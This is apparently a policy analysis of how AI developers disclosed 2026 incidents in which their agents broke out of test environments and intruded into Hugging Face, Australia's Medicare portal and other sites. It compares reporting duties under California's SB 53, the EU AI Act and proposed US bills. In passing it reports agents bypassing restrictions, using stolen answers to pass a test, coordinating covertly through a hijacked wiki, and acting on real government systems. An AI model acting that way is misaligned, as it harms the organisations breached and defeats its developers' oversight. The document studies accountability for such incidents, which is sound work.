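SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists three other Australian bodies whose sites were involved, in addition to the Medicare portal: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent that later broke into the Medicare portal had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute.

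### How the Australian government handled the warning

The government was also slow to respond after OpenAI emailed it. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox only once a day. They began testing the claim after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency.

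The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered them.

Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). In the days before, government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. The last two weeks of public silence were therefore at least partly the government's choice. OpenAI might also have kept quiet during that time to give the victim time to fix the flaw. The released documents, as described by Information Age, don't show whether OpenAI had planned its own announcement.

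Some of the government's delay was justified, because the agency had to verify the email and protect the server before drawing attention to it. But that doesn't explain why an email about an intrusion into a national health system went unread for a day and a half. The national audit office had already found the agency slow to report its own data breaches.

The same audit recommended that the government consider ways to give Services Australia timely notice when other organisations leak Medicare numbers and similar identifiers, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. This wouldn't have covered the OpenAI incident, in which the company found no sign that anyone's details had leaked. But the recommendation suggests that outsiders had no reliable way to tell the agency about more ordinary breaches either.

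Jane Hume, the deputy leader of the opposition Liberal Party, found it alarming that the government learned of the hack only because OpenAI told it, according to SBS News' *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach* (2026). Her complaint is fair, because the government might still not know about the hack if OpenAI had never sent the email.

### OpenAI's apology

OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. "We also should have handled our response better," the company wrote. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company accepted it should have notified the government promptly and worked with it in the days after discovering the breaches.

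Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then flew to Australia and apologised to members of parliament in person (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The company told the parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The apology seems to have helped. Albanese had earlier called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). After the apology, he said OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026).

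The government still set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for introducing an AI safety law in 2027. The effects of the breach and the delay can't be separated, but much of the prime minister's criticism concerned the delay, and OpenAI could have avoided that criticism by sending the same email four weeks earlier.

By contrast, Kamiya and colleagues found no detectable share price penalty for reporting a breach late. Governments may care more than investors about when a company tells them. If so, AI developers that depend on governments for contracts and permission to operate have more to lose by delaying than the share price studies suggest.

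### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's disclosure is the hardest to explain by the risk of exposure. The company announced its first three intrusions within a week of finding them, although neither of the victims it had reached by then had noticed anything. Under the concealment rule, a company with so little chance of being discovered would stay silent.

Silence may have been riskier than it looked, for two reasons. First, before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, few outsiders had reason to think that a developer's test records contained evidence of real intrusions. Afterwards, journalists, customers and officials could ask every developer whether it had checked. In the disclosure model, silence looks worse when outsiders are more confident that a company has news, as they now were about Anthropic. Second, a company that discloses after a rival attracts less attention than the first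 to do so, and Anthropic's intrusions were smaller than the one at Hugging Face.

Anthropic also had its reputation for safety and its upcoming share sale to consider. Its stated reasons may still have been sincere, but a developer with less to lose from exposure, or one that finds an intrusion when nobody is asking about intrusions, might act differently.

Google disclosed Gemini's May intrusions into three companies in September, after a newspaper asked about them. It is hard to know when, or whether, Google would otherwise have done so. A company may also tell its victims privately and decide that the public doesn't need to know. That serves the victims well enough if the company really has told them, but other developers don't learn what to look for in their own records.

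Meta confirmed a similar case. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported in August 2026 that one of Meta's models had entered a real company's systems.

The disclosures also led developers to discover more incidents. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's first review, and OpenAI's search of its own old records turned up the Medicare intrusion. Without the Hugging Face breach, which the victim detected, all of these might have stayed in the developers' files. Some of the incidents had happened months earlier, and the main change in July was that companies started looking, so the incidents of 2026 may not have been a sudden outbreak.

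### Why Hugging Face heard in a day and Australia in a month

OpenAI handled its two cases within a few weeks of each other. It told Hugging Face the same day it began to suspect that its agents were involved, but it took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia.

OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account. This explanation has some merit, because the review involved an enormous number of records and at least four Australian bodies. If OpenAI had told the agency that no personal information was involved and then had to correct itself, it would have faced criticism for that instead.

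But the explanation has three weaknesses. First, OpenAI had shared findings about Hugging Face in July and labelled them preliminary, so it knew it could report before it had a complete account. Second, the message it eventually sent was short. OpenAI may have needed weeks to verify it, but it could have warned about the flaw much sooner. Third, waiting did nothing to protect the portal. The owner of a vulnerable server mainly needs to know which server it is, not the complete account that investigators would find useful.

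Disorganisation probably explains more. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that harmful behaviour by agents didn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It promised to clarify who decides how to respond in such cases, including who coordinates notifying the people affected, which suggests that this was still unclear. OpenAI made that promise in the middle of the 29 days, after its staff had recorded the Medicare intrusion but before anyone had told the agency.

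Hugging Face may also have been easier to notify, because OpenAI was its customer and had spoken to it three days earlier. An American company might not know whom to call at an Australian welfare agency. The inbox for security tips was suitable for routine reports but a poor place to send news that the sender's own agent had broken in, because an agency that checks an inbox once a day doesn't expect emergencies there.

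However, the lack of a contact is a weak excuse for a company of OpenAI's size. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and later said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. There is no public evidence that Altman knew about it at the time. If he knew, he passed up an easy chance to tell the government. If he didn't, he still hadn't been told about a break-in at a government agency weeks after staff recorded it, which would be further evidence of disorganisation.

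The lack of a broad US duty to report probably made these problems worse. A clear legal deadline might have overcome several of them by forcing someone at OpenAI to decide when the investigation had gone on long enough. But a deadline only helps if a company recognises that it has something to report, and OpenAI's staff had misjudged the signs in May and June.

The remaining possibility is that OpenAI deliberately concealed the Medicare intrusion. If it had meant to keep the intrusion secret for good, it wouldn't have written to the victim, especially since the victim had noticed nothing in nearly three months. It also left a written record with a government, which could publish it and did. OpenAI may still have chosen to delay the news, perhaps to keep it from coming out alongside the report on Hugging Face. The dates are equally consistent with a deliberate delay and with a slow investigation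 that nobody was in charge of finishing.

### Whether investors were a reason

OpenAI and Anthropic both had a financial motive to keep incidents quiet, but the public record has no messages or testimony like those that showed what Uber's security chief feared.

The documents released in Australia can't fill that gap, because they come from the government's files. They include what OpenAI sent to officials, but not what its staff said to one another between 12 August and 10 September. To link the delay to investors, someone would need to find those discussions, or at least show that OpenAI was selling shares in those weeks and that buyers hadn't been told.

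Fear of investors also explains the overall pattern poorly. If it were developers' main concern, we would expect them to hide their worst incidents. OpenAI disclosed the more serious of its two incidents much faster than the other, though it had little chance of keeping that one secret. Anthropic was the most forthcoming of the three developers in the table, even though it had the most obvious reason to worry about investors that summer, since it was about to sell shares to the public.

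Google fits the theory best, because its parent company was already publicly traded and Google disclosed the intrusions only after a newspaper asked about them. But investors hardly reacted when the news came out. Google's executives may have worried about regulators or embarrassment, or they may have thought they didn't need to tell the public.

Three developers are too few to establish a pattern, and the sample includes only incidents that became public, as in the share price studies. It would miss a developer that found an intrusion in its records and told nobody, and that developer might well have been thinking about its investors. OpenAI's internal messages would be much better evidence about the 29 days in Australia than its dates are, and the Australian parliament's inquiry could ask for them.

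## Existing duties to report AI incidents and what they miss

No US federal law imposes a general duty to report AI incidents. California requires AI developers to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 2027, but these state laws cover so few events that the Hugging Face intrusion probably fell outside California's. The EU AI Act imposes a similar but broader duty on companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests of unreleased models. By early December 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents but had not opened formal proceedings.

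### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires "frontier developers" to report incidents. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training of the same model.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a note of whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have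 to.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. This confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for a developer.

A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a very powerful model before it earned enough revenue for the penalty to apply.

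Even the maximum penalty would hardly affect a large developer's decision whether to disclose an incident. In the earlier example, with a $1 billion loss from disclosure and a $4 billion loss from exposure, the penalty lowers the break-even chance of discovery from 25% to 24.99%.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but they can comply by saying nothing. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

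### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident under SB 53 is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

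A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

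The most surprising gap is the theft of model weights. A thief could copy the weights of the world's most powerful model, and the developer wouldn't have to report the theft itself unless somebody was hurt, by which time the public might already know. OpenAI wouldn't have had to report its 2023 intrusion under these rules either, because the hacker took design details rather than weights and nobody was injured.

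The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, but developers can report only the deception they notice, so the most successful deceptions will go unreported.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified

The first three categories are easy to rule out:

| Category | How it applies to the intrusion | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, but caused no injuries and limited financial damage | No |
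| Loss of control | OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer | Each part of the definition is open to argument | Doubtful |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that the incident might fall under the deception category, because the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public evidence in July didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

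The agents got around OpenAI's controls, since OpenAI had meant to deny them internet access. However, the definition requires them to have done so by deception. They exploited a software flaw, and it's not obvious that this deceives anyone, any more than breaking a lock does.

The next condition is that the deception took place outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met. The incident happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

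They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. An intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. One could reasonably reply that this condition concerns risk, not harm. Agents that escape a test and break into another company have demonstrated two of the behaviours in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is "material".

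California's officials decided that the incident didn't qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Sixteen days later, OpenAI published its technical report, which gave new details about the agents' unauthorised messages to one another. Those details bear on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, so Snow's view is weaker evidence of how the state would classify the incident now. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet.

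Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the test is circular. Officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what an incident implies about future risk, without details that only the developer has. A report is supposed to supply those details, but under SB 53 the developer must first decide that the incident meets the definition. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can interpret the definition narrowly, and nobody outside the company may know that an incident occurred.

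The narrow definition was partly a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI has since asked for a tougher law (*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, The Next Web).

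### Information that reaches California by other routes

SB 53 also lets members of the public report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public.

Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They could mention a test that went wrong, but they don't have to describe particular incidents. The law allows only staff who need the summaries to see them, and doesn't include them among the reports that it authorises officials to pass to other agencies. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions in state laws, because the federal government is usually better placed to deal with national security threats.

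### New York and Illinois

Fischer and Presta write that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Developers will have to report sooner than under California's law, but they will have few additional incidents to report because all three states use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met that definition.

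Illinois's law explicitly covers the development of models, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. This is relevant to the Hugging Face intrusion because the models involved were being tested inside OpenAI. But covering development doesn't help if the incident must still cause injury or meet the deception test. California's law has the same limitation, though its reporting form asks whether an incident involved internal use.

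### The missing federal duty

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such escapes. Item 1.05 covers only incidents that are material to investors. State breach notification laws cover only personal data, which most of the reported intrusions by AI agents didn't expose, according to Fischer and Presta.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, gives developers little reason to report break-ins that their AI agents commit without instructions. The Act punishes intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors would struggle to identify a person who intended such a break-in. A developer therefore has little need to seek lighter treatment from prosecutors by reporting it.

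In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The controls might help developers notice incidents earlier, but the accord does not legally require companies to report what they find.

Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter requirements, and developers could then comply with those requirements instead of the state's. The federal rule wouldn't have to require reports to California, so the state could lose direct access to them.

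### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks posed by the most powerful models. Providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules.

The Act sets no fixed deadline, but a voluntary code of practice does. Its limits include five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole code. A developer that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but has more room to argue about what that means.

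In November 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports, with guidance on what to include. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said companies must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan to take. California requires only a short description of what happened.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual turnover of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, or 900 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. In the earlier example, a fine of that size would lower the break-even chance of discovery from 25% to about 20%. California's penalty would have a much smaller effect, but even with the EU fine, concealment would still cost less on average if the chance of discovery were below that level.

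The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Regnier pointed out in September after the incidents at OpenAI (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power could discourage reporting, because the Commission might use it after an honest report as well as after a cover-up. If the risk of restrictions adds $1 billion to the cost of either outcome, the break-even chance in the example rises from about 20% to 34%, so concealment becomes more attractive. The developer would need some assurance that the Commission treats companies more leniently when they report an incident than when it catches them hiding one.

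### Whether the EU duty covers an unreleased model

OpenAI used at least two models in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, and the unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI considered chiefly responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 covers such a test.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, bases the case against coverage on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Huxiu reaches the same conclusion from the Act's definitions. A model used only for research, development or prototyping before its release doesn't count as a general-purpose AI model. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading,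 a developer that never releases a prototype isn't its provider and has no duty to report what the prototype does.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, argues in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was a released product available in Europe. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers tests before a model's release, so it is a poor fit for a model that people can already buy.

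OpenAI has two possible arguments against a duty to report, but neither seems decisive. It could say that it was not testing the version it sold, because it had switched off the safety filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and that the released model may have played only a small part in the attack. But if a released model counted as a research project again once a filter was removed, a developer could avoid the duty whenever it ran a test without the usual safeguards, which is when an incident is most likely.

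Article 55 probably covers an incident in which a released model took a significant part. It is much harder to apply to an incident caused entirely by a prototype, because the Act's definitions depend heavily on release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also think that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The gap matters because developers often run their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them. A retailer's duty to report a data breach doesn't depend on whether the hacked software was for sale. Likewise, the intrusion at Hugging Face was the same regardless of which model OpenAI planned to release.

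### Whether the intrusion was serious enough

Even if the Act covers the test, OpenAI had to report it only if it was a serious incident. The table applies the main grounds:

| Ground | How it applies to the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Death or injury | None |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | None reported, and a platform for sharing AI models probably isn't critical infrastructure |
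| Infringement of fundamental rights | Arguable if the agents exposed personal data, but otherwise unlikely |
| Serious harm to property | Hugging Face had to investigate and secure its systems, which may not be serious enough |
| Cybersecurity breach, under the Commission's guidance | Yes |

Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition arguably excludes the intrusion. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. A company that has signed the code would find it awkward to deny that a break-in at another company was a cybersecurity breach, but one that hasn't signed could argue that the Commission added a category that isn't in the law.

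The EU definition is still considerably wider than California's, because it doesn't require 50 casualties, $1 billion of damage or proof that a model deceived anyone. But if an agent misbehaves without causing measurable harm, a developer may reasonably conclude that neither law requires a report.

### What the deadlines would have meant for the Medicare portal

The Medicare intrusion shows how much depends on a law's trigger and recipient as well as its deadline. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Suppose that each rule had applied, and that its clock had started on 12 August:

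| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August |

Any of these limits would have required a report at least two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But the intrusion caused no injuries, so it would have been hard to fit under the state definition, for much the same reasons as the one at Hugging Face.

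A report might also not have reached the organisation that was breached. SB 53 requires developers to tell officials in California, and Article 55 requires them to tell the AI Office in Brussels. Neither requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model broke into. OpenAI could have met both deadlines while Services Australia continued to run a vulnerable server, unless an official who read the report decided to warn the Australian government.

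### What OpenAI reported to the EU

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The report doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted a legal duty to file it, because the intrusion was already public and a company that expects questions from a regulator may report an incident as a precaution.

Accounts conflict over another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. They used it for about two months in the spring to pass messages to one another and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web, Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew weeks before the company said anything publicly.

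Two days after OpenAI's confirmation, Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from the company, according to a Brussels Times story about the wiki, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the report concerned the wiki, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Perhaps Regnier was referring to the report about Hugging Face and some journalists misunderstood, or perhaps Euractiv was mistaken. The Commission didn't publish the report, and Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

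There is less doubt about the RubyGems case. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, in May, partly by looking for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about exploiting flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report.

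Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incidents" narrowly, since it had reported its worst known incident but not this one. That is plausible, but the missing report isn't good evidence of concealment. If OpenAI's account is accurate, there was nothing serious to report. Even if the researchers are right, an attempt to find a flaw may not count as a breach.

Outsiders discovered both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. A duty to report serious incidents can't help with those that a developer hasn't noticed or has judged harmless. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster and disclosed further cases. The framework may bring more incidents to light, but OpenAI decides what goes into it.

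### The AI Office's enquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether companies ran models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

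The AI Office also sought information about the intrusions themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates those requests to October. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. It isn't clear how far these requests overlapped with the August ones.

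Formal requests for information may be more useful than the duty to report, because a company that answers with a vague summary risks a fine from the Commission for supplying incomplete information. But the AI Office has to know what to ask about. It asked about the intrusions after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed them, and it could hardly have asked about an incident that neither company had mentioned and no outsider had found.

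Several news reports in October described the Commission's enquiries as an investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by 6 December, when Stanciuc summarised the report.

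Those proceedings, if they happen, may not settle what Article 55 requires developers to report. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is a separate duty under the Act. The Commission could fine a company for failing to foresee that its model might escape, and not decide whether the company had to report the escape. A case about risk assessment would still test whether the Act covers research on unreleased models, and a court ruling that it doesn't would probably weaken the duty to report too.

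## Choosing what must be reported, how fast and to whom

Each part of a reporting rule gives a developer some room to withhold information. The developer may decide that an incident doesn't meet the criteria for reporting or that the reporting period hasn't started, and the rule may let it tell a regulator without telling the victim. Several proposals from 2026 would leave less room, mainly by covering incidents that hurt nobody and by shortening the time allowed. When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. The hardest choice is who should receive the report, because a confidential report harms a developer far less than a public one but doesn't warn the people affected.

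### The main proposals

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June to give the government "the information needed to act quickly", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). LegiScan's page on the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July and would also require outside audits of large developers. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

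In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). A month later, the research organisation GovAI published its own recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies then published on preparing for and responding to incidents. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has no statutory authority. A developer that ignored its demand would therefore risk political trouble but not a fine.

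| Proposal | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed events and dangerous abilities, including some near misses | 7 days from knowing or reasonably believing | The Commerce Department, which informs leaders in Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Four kinds of event, three of which don't require harm | 72 hours | Commerce would set the procedures, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports |
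| OpenAI's request | Conduct that could breach a third party's security, including during training and testing | No change reported | No change reported |
| GovAI's brief | Near misses, and incidents in training, testing and internal use | Early reporting, with legal protection as an incentive | Governments, with lessons passed to the whole industry |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Loss of control over an agent, and near misses | Immediate, according to the White House | Three federal agencies |

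A bipartisan group of senators proposed another bill in September that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### Harm and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, railways and nuclear power, for lessons that might apply to AI. It cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm and about 82% caused none. If AI incidents followed that pattern, a rule limited to major harm would produce fewer than 10 reports for every 1,000 incidents. Nobody has measured this for AI, but neither the Hugging Face intrusion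 nor the Medicare one injured anyone.

The FRONTIER Act would keep SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident but drop the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to model weights would count, as would any loss of control of a model. A developer would therefore have to report stolen weights even if the thief never used them. The Hugging Face intrusion would also be much easier to classify. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it was later able to shut down. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, which didn't involve weights, would still not count as a critical safety incident.

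The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require developers to report near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The bill's examples of luck include the actions of a third party and a user's lack of ability or intent. If an agent tried to post instructions for attacking a power grid and the upload failed only because the website was down, the developer would have to report it, but not an upload that its own filter had blocked.

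This limit reduces the number of reports, but it also excludes useful ones. Hoefer argues that a large collection of reports could show which safeguards catch failures, and a regulator can't learn that if it hears only about the failures that safeguards missed. The developer would also decide whether luck or its safeguards had prevented the harm, and it would prefer to credit the safeguards.

The federal guidance is broader. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. It also covers events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to complete a practice copy of a US government form had found the real form online. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the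 State Department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this looks like an incident under the guidance. The episode would be hard to fit under the AI Incident Reporting Act's near-miss clause, since unfinished visa forms pose little threat to national security. But a model that acts on a real system during an exercise could do far more damage another time.

### The risk of too many reports

A rule that requires companies to report a very wide range of incidents could make the serious ones hard to find. At Services Australia, about one in 143 potential privacy incidents turned out to be a serious breach. If AI near misses had the same ratio and an official took two hours to read each report, finding one serious case would take 286 hours on average, or about seven working weeks.

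A narrow trigger has drawbacks too, because it can exclude warnings like those before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff saw signs that agents had taken control of an internal server. The intrusion began on 11 July. If those signs had met the trigger, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, and a seven-day limit by 12 July, a day after the intrusion began. Even the earlier report would have helped only if an official had understood it and acted within three days. A report on the signs that staff noticed in late May would have given officials more than a month to act.

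Governments can also accept many reports and sort them quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the sorting of incident information among the choices that California must make early. It also concludes that the state will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. This advice may carry unusual weight because one of the writers now works at the California office that receives the incident reports. Another writer has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, both companies that the law regulates.

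Wei and Heim found that systems for reporting near misses are usually voluntary, while compulsory reporting is mostly for severe harm. GovAI would require developers to report near misses too. (The proposals aren't fully independent, because Kevin Wei works at GovAI and helped to write the Carnegie report.) Compulsory reports make more sense for near misses like the one on 5 July, because a developer worried about its reputation is unlikely to volunteer them. For minor cases, a regulator might need only a count, which large developers could add to the summaries they already send California every three months.

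### A list of events or the company's judgment

Wei and Heim give an example of how companies respond to a vague rule. American car makers had to give the regulator documents about safety defects, but the requirements were unclear about which documents counted. During investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety, or gave misleading answers. One later recalled its vehicles for exactly the faults the regulator had identified.

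A list of specific events leaves less to argue about, because whether someone copied a model's weights is a question of fact, while judging whether an incident "materially increased" a risk is partly a matter of opinion. But companies can exploit gaps in a list. When some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies didn't report thefts in which the hacker had also taken the key. A list also goes out of date, though the AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department add new events by regulation.

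That bill still relies on the developer's judgment in places. A developer would have to report an attempted theft of weights only if it reasonably thought the attempt had a credible prospect of success. The bill covers models' abilities as well as events, including the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks. Many leading models can already find software vulnerabilities, so developers might have to report nearly every new leading model, even if nothing had gone wrong.

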